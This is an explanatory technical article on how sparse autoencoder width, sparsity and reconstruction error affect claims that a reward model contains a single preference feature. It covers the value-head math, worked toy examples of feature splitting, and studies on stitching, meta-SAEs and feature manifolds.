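# How sparse autoencoder width, sparsity and error affect claims of a single preference feature

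## What a preference feature is and how a sparse autoencoder finds one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned list. Interpretability researchers hope each direction matches something a person can name, such as French text or a false statement. They have applied the method to language models since about 2023 and, more recently, to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Among other things, they look for a *preference feature*, a property represented inside the model that the model uses to tell good answers from bad ones.

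Finding one unit that is active on good answers and inactive on bad ones doesn't show that the model has a single preference feature. The unit is part of the autoencoder, and another autoencoder with more units, or with a different limit on how many can be active together, might have five such units or none. The phrase "single preference feature" can also mean at least three things, and one of them is true of almost any reward model because of how people build these models.

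### Preference pairs, reward models and the value head

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the *activation*, with $d$ entries (4,096 in the open model Llama-3.1-8B). The later layers compute everything about the text from these vectors.

Developers teach a model what people like using *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Human annotators usually supply the labels, sometimes with help from another language model. Developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which maps a prompt and an answer to one number $r(x,y)$. They build it by replacing a pretrained language model's output head with a scalar *value head*, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*.

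The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward margin*. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means maximising the product of these probabilities over all pairs, which is equivalent to minimising the average of their negative logarithms, $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. A margin of −1, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, gives a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31.

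Each pair's gradient is weighted by $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no effect on training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the gradients as largest where the two scores are similar, but under the formula, pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have even larger weights.

A preference label doesn't record why an annotator chose an answer. If annotators preferred one answer because it was correct and another because it was courteous, both labels affect the loss in the same way, by pushing the preferred answer's score above the other's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limitation of the method as "scalar collapse", since an answer may be safe but unhelpful and the model still has to give it a single score. In the ideal case, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural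 Language Human Feedback* (2026), the score approximates a weighted sum over many dimensions of quality. In practice, a trait that is common among winning answers, such as a polite tone, may gain weight on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant.

The value head itself is very simple. Write $h$ for the top-layer activation at the last token of the answer. Then

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h + b,$$

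where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ a constant. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives this as the widely used form. In the standard recipe, as laid out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the outputs at all earlier tokens go unused. *CRISP* (2026), a study of culturally appropriate answers, follows the same design on two Qwen3 models: $w$ starts out random, and training then adjusts both $w$ and the whole network beneath it.

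### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, lightly adapted, the encoder turns an activation $h$ into $M$ non-negative numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i.$$

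Each $z_i$ is the activation of one *latent*, and $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. The full set of latents is the *dictionary*. The function $\phi$ sets most of the $z_i$ to zero, so that a handful of directions must account for each activation. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on activity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them.

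There are four common ways to enforce sparsity:

- The original version uses a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the $z_i$.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values for each activation, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
- The Gated version computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the decision about whether.
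- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes anything below it and penalises the number of active latents directly.

Researchers developed the later designs partly to correct a bias in the L1 version. If a latent's correct value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1-z)^2 + z$, which gives a learned value of $z = 1/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain *shrinkage*, the systematic underestimation of how active a latent is. In preference work, an L1 dictionary can therefore understate how much a latent adds to a score even when the latent's direction is correct.

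The dictionary learns to reconstruct activations from a few active latents at a time, and its loss has no term for quality or preference. If there is a preference latent, researchers pick it out after training.

### Width, L0 and unexplained variance

Three numbers describe a trained dictionary. The first is *dictionary width*, $M$, the number of latents, which researchers choose before training and papers often give as a multiple of $d$. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at seven widths, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, on one layer of the same model. The number of features in the model stayed the same across these widths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), formally distinguishes the width, which is a setting of the fit, from the unknown number of features.

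Widths vary a good deal across preference studies. Zhang and colleagues use sixteen times the activation's dimension, or 65,536 latents for $d$ = 4,096. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a Gated dictionary of 16,384 latents, trained on a reward model's activations.

*L0* is the average number of latents active on one input. A TopK dictionary fixes L0 at $K$. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 3/64 of the activation's dimension $d$, which gives 192 active latents at $d$ = 4,096. In L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, L0 results from training and depends on $\lambda$.

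The *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU, measures what the dictionary misses:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the average every time. The missing part, $h - \hat h$, is the *residual*.

Lieberum and colleagues caution that FVU doesn't account for an error's downstream effects. This matters for a value head, whose score depends only on the activation's component along $w$. FVU counts an error along $w$, which changes the score, the same as an equally large error orthogonal to $w$, which doesn't. A low FVU also doesn't show that the latents are meaningful. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide dictionary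 with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each, but would be of no interest.

### Latents and features

From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any dictionary finds it. A *latent* is one unit of one dictionary. Researchers who use the method hope that latents match features, but whether they do is disputed.

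Papers use these terms inconsistently. Lieberum and colleagues introduced "latent" for the learned directions to distinguish them from features, and noted that earlier papers, including some of their own, used "feature" for both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reserve "feature" for what Lieberum and colleagues call a latent. Many preference papers do the same, so a reported "feature for helpfulness" is usually a latent. On its own, such a report can establish at most a *preference latent*, which is a latent whose activation separates preferred from rejected answers or changes a reward score.

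The usual way to find a preference feature is to run both answers of many preference pairs through the model and the encoder and compare each latent's activation on the two answers. Zhang and colleagues do this with a set of safety pairs and select the latent with the highest score. Gao and colleagues use a more general test for known properties. For each latent, they fit a logistic regression that predicts a yes-or-no label from that latent alone, then keep the best result across the dictionary. Such procedures always select a latent, even when the next best is nearly as good.

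In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) track how the activation of one "anchor" latent per model family changes under six training methods. They choose the latent with the highest average activation on content-bearing tokens and later check whether it is relevant to preference. Their dictionary is small, with 4,096 latents, of which 64 are active, and was trained on 200,000 tokens, whereas Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens. The paper also gives the Llama anchor's index as 15132, which does not fit a width of 4,096. A shift in one such latent shows that something about the model changed, but it is weak evidence about how many preference features there are.

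A latent can also separate good examples from bad ones because of a confound such as length. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a JumpReLU dictionary to compare 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward pieces are longer, so a latent that tracks length or completeness would separate the two sets even if it had nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning.

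### Three meanings of "single"

Someone who reports a single preference feature may be making any of these claims:

- A readout claim: one direction in the activations gives the score.
- A causal claim: one latent accounts for most of the score.
- A concept claim: one property underlies all of the model's judgments of quality.

The readout claim is true by construction at the last layer of a reward model with a linear value head. The score is $w^\top h + b$, so the margin between two answers is

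$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = w^\top (h_w - h_l),$$

with $h_w$ and $h_l$ the activations for the preferred and the rejected answer. Any change to $h$ at right angles to $w$ leaves the score where it was. The single direction $w$ therefore carries all of it. This holds even before training, when $w$ is random and the scores are noise, which is a fair sign that it says nothing about what the model has learned.

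Nor does it limit the number of features. Suppose the activation is a sum of feature directions $v_j$, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, $a_j$. Then

$$r = b + \sum_j a_j\,(w^\top v_j),$$

and the sum may run over two features or ten thousand. For a toy case, let the activation have two coordinates, correctness and courtesy, with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$. A correct but curt answer at $(1, 0)$ scores 2. A wrong but very courteous answer at $(0, 2)$ also scores 2. One direction reads out both scores exactly, and the reasons for them have nothing in common.

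*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, treats the one-row head as the standard case but also covers model families with several objectives or with gates. If a gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, there may be no fixed direction that gives the score.

At earlier layers the claim has to be tested empirically, because nonlinear layers lie between the activation and the head. Sinha and colleagues test something close to it in language models without a value head. At each layer they take the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected answers, and train a linear classifier to tell whether it is chosen minus rejected or the reverse. The classifier works best in early-middle or middle-late layers, and how well it works depends on the training method. This shows where preference information is easy to read, but the classifier may still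 be adding up many features to get its answer, just as $w$ does.

The causal claim needs a dictionary before it means anything. With $e = h - \hat h$ for the residual, the last-layer score splits into

$$r = \big(b + w^\top b_{\text{dec}}\big) + \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top e.$$

Latent $i$ contributes $z_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ to the score, so setting it to zero while holding the rest fixed lowers the score by exactly this amount. The claim that one latent causes most of the score means that its term outweighs all the others combined, including the residual's, over a wide range of answers.

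The share of a preference score that comes from a single latent can depend entirely on the dictionary. In the toy case, a correct and courteous answer at $(1, 1)$ scores 3. A dictionary with one latent for correctness and one for courtesy attributes 2 points to the first and 1 to the second. Another dictionary might have a latent along the diagonal between them, which alone reconstructs the activation perfectly and contributes all 3 points. If correct answers in the data are nearly always courteous, a sparsity penalty favours the diagonal latent, because it reconstructs the activation with one active latent instead of two. Switching from the first dictionary to the second raises the largest latent's share from two thirds to the whole score, without changing the model or the score itself.

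Zhang and colleagues attach the value head to the latents themselves, so $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$ with no residual term, and each latent's actual contribution is $z_i w_i$. Their printed examples include latents for calculation and programming, with a head weight of $+8.0 \times 10^{-4}$, ethical considerations ($+7.1 \times 10^{-4}$), derogatory language ($-8.3 \times 10^{-4}$) and harmful advice ($-8.8 \times 10^{-4}$). No single latent appears to dominate in these examples, but they are hand-picked, and the contributions also depend on the activations $z_i$.

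The concept claim is the strongest, and it is about the model rather than any dictionary. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A claim reaches the second level if a stated kind of decoder can read a value off the activations, the third if the feature's own direction is recovered, the fifth if interventions show that the feature changes behaviour along the claimed path, and the sixth if the explanation predicts new cases it was not fitted to. The readout claim gets no further than the second level, while a causal claim supported by intervention approaches the fifth. The claim that one concept underlies every judgment of quality should also meet the third and sixth levels, on mathematics as much as on safety or small talk.

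The causal claim can also be true without the concept claim, and vice versa. The diagonal latent above accounts for the whole score but represents two concepts. Conversely, a model might have one concept of quality that a wide dictionary splits across many narrow latents, none of which has much effect on the score alone.

*SparseRM* (2025) shows how hard it is to rule out the second possibility, even for a preference as narrow as truthfulness. It lists the ten latents most tied to that preference at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open chat model, and classes four as directly about judging whether a statement is correct. Those four latents could be separate features or parts of a single feature. The latent numbers run as high as 86761, so the dictionary is wide. Lieberum and colleagues released another dictionary for the same layer of the same model with only 16,384 latents, and there is no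 reason to expect that it would also have four latents about judging correctness.

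## Dictionary width: how one preference latent becomes several

When researchers train dictionaries of different widths on the same activations, they often find that one latent in the narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in the wide one. This is called *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a mathematics latent that might split into one for algebra and another for geometry, though the paper is mostly about a related fault, in which the general latent survives but fails to activate in some cases. A latent for good answers could also split into more specific latents.

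### A worked example

Suppose a model represents three properties along three directions, $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The direction $p$ is present in every good answer, $c_1$ in polite answers and $c_2$ in correct ones. Half of the good answers are polite and the other half are correct, so their activations are $p + c_1$ or $p + c_2$, equally often. Decoder directions have length 1 and the decoder's bias is zero. (In real data these answers would be a small share of the inputs, so the bias couldn't do much to fit them.)

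With only one latent, the best direction is along the average of the two activations, $p + (c_1 + c_2)/2$. The dictionary reconstructs every good answer as this average. The error is $(c_1 - c_2)/2$ for a polite answer and $(c_2 - c_1)/2$ for a correct one, so the squared error is $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$ for both. The latent is equally active on both kinds of good answer, so it looks like a single quality latent.

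With two latents, the dictionary can have one along $p + c_1$ and one along $p + c_2$. Each perfectly reconstructs its half of the answers, and only one is active at a time. The encoder can compute the first latent's activation from $c_1$ and the second's from $c_2$, without using $p$, because the decoder adds $p$ back in both cases.

With three latents, the dictionary could match the model's own directions, $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The error is again zero, but every answer now needs two active latents.

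| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | L0 | L1 | Loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p + (c_1+c_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |

The last column is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 penalty, ignoring shrinkage, which would change each total by less than 0.01. A second latent lowers the loss a lot, so the quality latent splits. A third latent doesn't reverse the split, because the loss is lower when the dictionary keeps $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$ and leaves the third latent idle or uses it for something else. A TopK dictionary with $K = 1$ couldn't use the three-latent solution. With $K = 2$, both solutions reconstruct perfectly and have the same loss.

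Now add a value head that reads only $p$, so that every good answer scores 1. The single latent in the narrow dictionary contributes the full point on every good answer. In the two-latent dictionary, each latent contributes the full point on half of the answers and nothing on the rest. In the three-latent dictionary, the latent for $p$ contributes everything and the other two contribute nothing. The number of preference latents is therefore one, two and one in the three dictionaries, for the same model and the same scores. The narrow dictionary gives the right count here, but its latent isn't quite the right feature, since its cosine similarity with $p$ is only 0.82. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

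The same thing happens when good answers come in more styles. With $k$ equally common styles, $c_1$ to $c_k$, one latent leaves a squared error of $1 - 1/k$, and $k$ latents reduce it to zero with an L1 of 1.41. With ten styles, the single latent has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with $p$, because averaging over more styles shrinks each style's contribution to the latent. As the number of styles grows, the narrow dictionary therefore reconstructs these activations worse, but its latent gets closer to the shared feature. In the wide dictionary, each of the ten latents is active on a tenth of the good answers, and none of them looks like a general preference latent.

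### Splits in trained models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of different widths on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not recognize at first.

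Bricken and colleagues followed three latents for technical writing from the narrowest dictionary to the wider ones and found that latents could merge as well as split. A wider dictionary therefore does more than subdivide the latents of a narrower one. A preference latent in a wide dictionary could combine parts of two latents from the narrow dictionary, only one of which separated good answers from bad.

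Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Latents whose directions were close together tended to have related meanings across all three dictionaries. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of latents were inactive in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. The widest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many active ones. A study that compares preference latents across widths should count the active latents too.

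A very wide dictionary can still contain a general latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes one in its million-latent dictionary that was active on many kinds of programming mistake, including division by zero, array overflow and misspelled variable names, in Python, C and Scheme. It wasn't active on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers forced the latent to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message, and when they forced it to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The latent broadly tracks whether something is wrong, though it isn't a preference latent. The researchers suspected that the model had many other features for other kinds of error, so this latent doesn't show that the model has a single error feature.

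*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar mixture for dictionaries trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole documents. Some latents in a wide dictionary closely matched a latent in a narrow one, some split up the documents that a narrow latent covered, and some had no close counterpart. The last group means that a wider dictionary can have more preference latents even if none have split, because the narrow dictionary missed a feature.

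### Stitching and completeness

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to tell split features from newly found ones. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is the only such set (unique), nothing is missing from it (complete), and none of its units break down into smaller ones (atomic). If a wide enough dictionary gave a canonical set, we could count its preference latents to find out how many preference features the model has.

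Their first method, *stitching*, adds latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls when they add a latent, the latent supplies information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already represented much of the same information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a latent a *reconstruction latent*, and it should replace the corresponding latents in the narrow dictionary rather than be added alongside them.

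In the worked example, adding $p + c_1$ to the one-latent dictionary makes the reconstruction of polite answers too large, which raises their squared error from 0.5 to 1.5 and the average over all good answers from 0.5 to 1. Replacing the single latent with both $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$ brings the error to zero. Both are therefore reconstruction latents. The narrow dictionary already had a quality feature but lacked detail about good answers.

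Leask and colleagues applied this to eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two of the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they counted a latent from the wider dictionary as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below a threshold with every direction in the narrower one. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at which latents lowered the error.

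The two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries had 768 and 1,536 latents, and 657 of the wider dictionary's latents had no close match in the narrower one. Adding all the latents below the 0.7 similarity threshold to the narrow dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the narrow dictionary's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The wider dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. When the two dictionaries had the same width, 94% of latents were reconstruction latents, so chance differences between training runs can't account for most of the novel ones.

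The researchers then turned the dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288 by repeated doubling. At each doubling they first added the novel latents one by one, which raised L0, and then swapped in groups of reconstruction latents, which nearly always lowered it. Most individual swaps slightly increased the error, but the swapping stage reduced it on average. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the benefit of splitting comes from needing fewer active latents at once.

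These results are strong evidence that the narrow dictionaries were incomplete. A researcher who finds one preference latent among 768 can't conclude that the model has no second preference feature, because the dictionary may have no latent for it. The classification into novel and reconstruction latents is less secure, because it depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by inspection and that differed a good deal between the two models. Moving the threshold could change whether a latent near it counts as a new preference feature or as part of an old one.

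In the same experiments, the average latent was active less often in wider dictionaries. L0 rose only from 35.2 in GPT-2's narrowest dictionary to 43.9 in its widest, so the average latent went from being active on one token in 22 to one in about 2,200. Some latents are active much more often than average, but a preference latent that is active on most good answers would be unusual in the widest dictionary. A researcher who judged by typical latents would expect preference to be spread across several of them.

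### Meta-dictionaries and atomicity

Completeness is not enough, because wide dictionaries do more than add missing features. Leask and colleagues also found latents in wide dictionaries that closely resembled several narrow-dictionary latents at once, and suspected that these were combinations of the narrow ones. For example, a narrow dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, with two active for each coloured shape. A wider one might have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active at a time. The wider dictionary is sparser, but its "blue square" latent is no more basic than "blue" or "square".

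To test for this, they trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrites each latent's direction as a sum of a few *meta-latents*. They used the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each original latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

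To test whether such breakdowns made sense to another language model, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would get 20%. The meta-latents were also similar to latents from a 3,072-latent dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest matches from an ordinary narrow dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in wide dictionaries therefore seem to combine properties that narrow dictionaries represent separately.

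This is good evidence against treating each latent in a wide dictionary as one atomic feature, but weaker evidence that the meta-latents are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder with its own width and sparsity setting, and changing either might have split the Einstein latent differently.

A set of preference latents could have the same structure. With four kinds of merit and five styles, a dictionary with one latent for each combination needs 20 latents, while one with separate latents for merits and styles needs nine. If a researcher found 20 latents that separated preferred from rejected answers, but each was just a merit plus a style, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had 20 separate preference features. Leask and colleagues did not experiment on a reward model, but Zhang and colleagues ran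 their own width sweep on one.

### Three readings of a split

It remains unclear what a split implies about the model. The wide latents might be finer features that the model has, pieces of one feature with several dimensions, or combinations that exist only because they lower the dictionary's loss. Close decoder directions are expected in all three cases, so they don't distinguish between them. Finer features of the same kind may have similar effects and hence similar directions, pieces of one feature lie next to each other, and combinations share an ingredient, as $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$ share $p$.

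Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised list of features. A narrower dictionary covers about the same content with less specific features. In support, they found that split latents often had different effects on the model's predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while a more specific latent for "the" in machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

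If this reading is right, a single preference latent in a narrow dictionary summarizes several preference features, and wider dictionaries give better counts. Bricken and colleagues thought this reading made the correct number of latents less important than it first seems, because a narrow dictionary is still a useful summary. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but it doesn't support a claim that there is exactly one preference feature, since a narrow dictionary would show a single latent whether the model had one such feature or ten.

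In a reward model, finer preference features should affect the score differently. In the worked example they don't, because the value head depends only on $p$ and both split latents add 1. If the head also added 0.5 for politeness, so that $w = p + 0.5\,c_1$, the latent for polite good answers would add 1.5 and the latent for correct ones would still add 1. The narrow dictionary's single latent would add 1.25 to both. The split would then reflect a real difference in how the model scores answers, although both latents would still contain the same feature $p$.

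If the list of features is finite, the count should also stop growing at some width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on toy networks with 64 hidden neurons that solve three parity problems, each of which involves determining whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. The task limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every width tested, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared.

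This is compatible with the worked example, where the L1 penalty makes the split solution better than the three-latent one, because even a tiny penalty is enough there and a larger one doesn't create further splits once the error is zero. In the toy networks, a weak penalty probably lets the dictionary use more latents for small gains in reconstruction. The plateau is encouraging, but a plateau in a toy network with a known task doesn't show that the count would level off in a reward model, or that it would level off at the number of real features. In the worked example, the count levels off at two.

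**Pieces of one larger feature.** So far, each feature has been a single direction that varies in strength. Some features may need several dimensions. Days of the week, for instance, could lie around a circle. Researchers call such a shape a *feature manifold*. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 dictionaries on points from a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss. Each latent covered an arc, and the arcs got shorter as the dictionary got wider. Dozens of latents could fit around the circle before the loss stopped falling, even though the data contained only one feature.

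They also worked out when this would crowd out other features. Let feature $i$ be present with probability $p_i$, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on that feature when $n_i$ latents cover it. If each latent serves only one feature and features occupy orthogonal subspaces, the dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $N$ is the width. If every feature is simply present or absent at a fixed strength, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary covers the $N$ most common features and never splits any of them. A general preference feature would be common, so even a narrow dictionary should have a latent for it, and a wider one should still have only one.

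Manifolds change this because more latents keep lowering $L_i$. Suppose that the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $L_i \propto n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its width. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

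With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about 5.4 times as many features and uses the remaining latents to cover common manifolds more finely. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single manifold among otherwise simple features took up most of a dictionary of 100 million latents, which found only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models. Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem for many values of $\alpha$. To estimate $\alpha$, they looked at how often latents were active in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, from which they suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so those slopes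 would make $\alpha$ negative. They warn that splits and combinations distort the frequencies, so this estimate is weak evidence either way.

The best evidence against large-scale tiling comes from Michaud and colleagues' toy experiments. When points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, extra latents stopped helping the dictionaries after about two per dimension. The latents formed a set of axes for the space, one for each positive and negative direction, instead of covering the surface in small patches. Such variation in distance is probably realistic. Chris Olah argues in a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, that a multidimensional feature can still count as linear if it adds to other features and scaling it up represents a more intense version of it. Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma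 Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found few latents with nearly identical neighbours. They examined one dictionary of about 262,000 latents more closely and found that these near-identical neighbours were dead.

The number of preference latents in a wide dictionary depends a good deal on how the model represents degrees of quality. If a better answer has more of $p$, the dictionary would gain little from splitting the feature. It might still need two latents, one for good answers and one for bad, because latents can't take negative values. If the model instead places poor, fair and excellent answers at different points on a curve, with similar strength at each, a wide dictionary could have many latents that each cover a small range of quality. It would be a mistake to count these as separate preference features, because they represent positions on one scale.

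**Some splits come from the loss.** In the worked example, the model has a single feature $p$, and the dictionary splits it to reduce the sparsity penalty. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives a similar case with two yes-or-no features, A and B. A dictionary can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". If all four combinations, including neither, are equally common, using three latents lowers the average L0 from 1 to 0.75. If A is "good" and B is "polite", the three-latent dictionary has two latents for good answers where the model has one feature. According to the paper, a split that introduces a new distinction is desirable, but dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts may take up space without explaining anything more.

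Michaud and colleagues leave this mechanism out of their model because they assume that each latent serves only one feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, since extra latents can be used to increase sparsity as well as to represent more features. Some evidence suggests that the amount of splitting also depends on the training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output almost always had decoder directions closer to right angles than ordinary dictionaries did, which it interprets as less splitting. This measure is indirect, and the paper says it needs more analysis. But if changing the loss reduces the number of preference latents for the same model, at least some of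 those latents came from the loss.

On this reading, a count from a wide dictionary is too high, and the right count is the number of shared ingredients that make up the combinations. A meta-SAE is one way to look for them. The three readings can also all be true at once. A wide dictionary might capture a real difference between honesty and helpfulness, use several latents for degrees of helpfulness, and combine each with the language of the answer. The evidence for combinations is currently the most direct, because Leask and colleagues took latents apart and got recognisable pieces, but it comes from GPT-2 Small and not from a reward model.

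### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied two language models and didn't use the very wide dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues used.

This seems right for detection. A researcher who wants a latent that picks out rude answers can test the best latent at each width and keep the most accurate one. Leask and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight labelled datasets, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text, using a single latent from each GPT-2 dictionary. Accuracy didn't simply rise or fall with width, and the pattern differed between datasets. In a separate test, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts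 stayed intact. Results tended to get worse in wider dictionaries, though not at every step. So no width is best for everything, and the best width for finding a preference latent might be a poor choice for removing it.

The number of latents changes with dictionary width. If a researcher chooses a narrow dictionary because it has one clear preference latent, that choice partly determines the count. A commenter on Demian Till's 2024 post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* argues that splitting features too much is better than splitting them too little, since one can still trace how a model works after some features are cut into smaller pieces. That argument is reasonable for tracing, but it doesn't help with counting features, because the extra pieces inflate the count.

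Too much splitting also makes it harder to pass any test that requires one latent to dominate. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores latents one at a time and finds that fewer pass its thresholds in Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary of 32,768 latents, than in Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384. One explanation it offers is that the wider dictionary splits what the narrower one represents with a single latent into a sum of two, each of which scores lower alone. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models also differ. Splitting can lower a preference latent's share of a score in the same way, as in the earlier toy case of correctness and courtesy.

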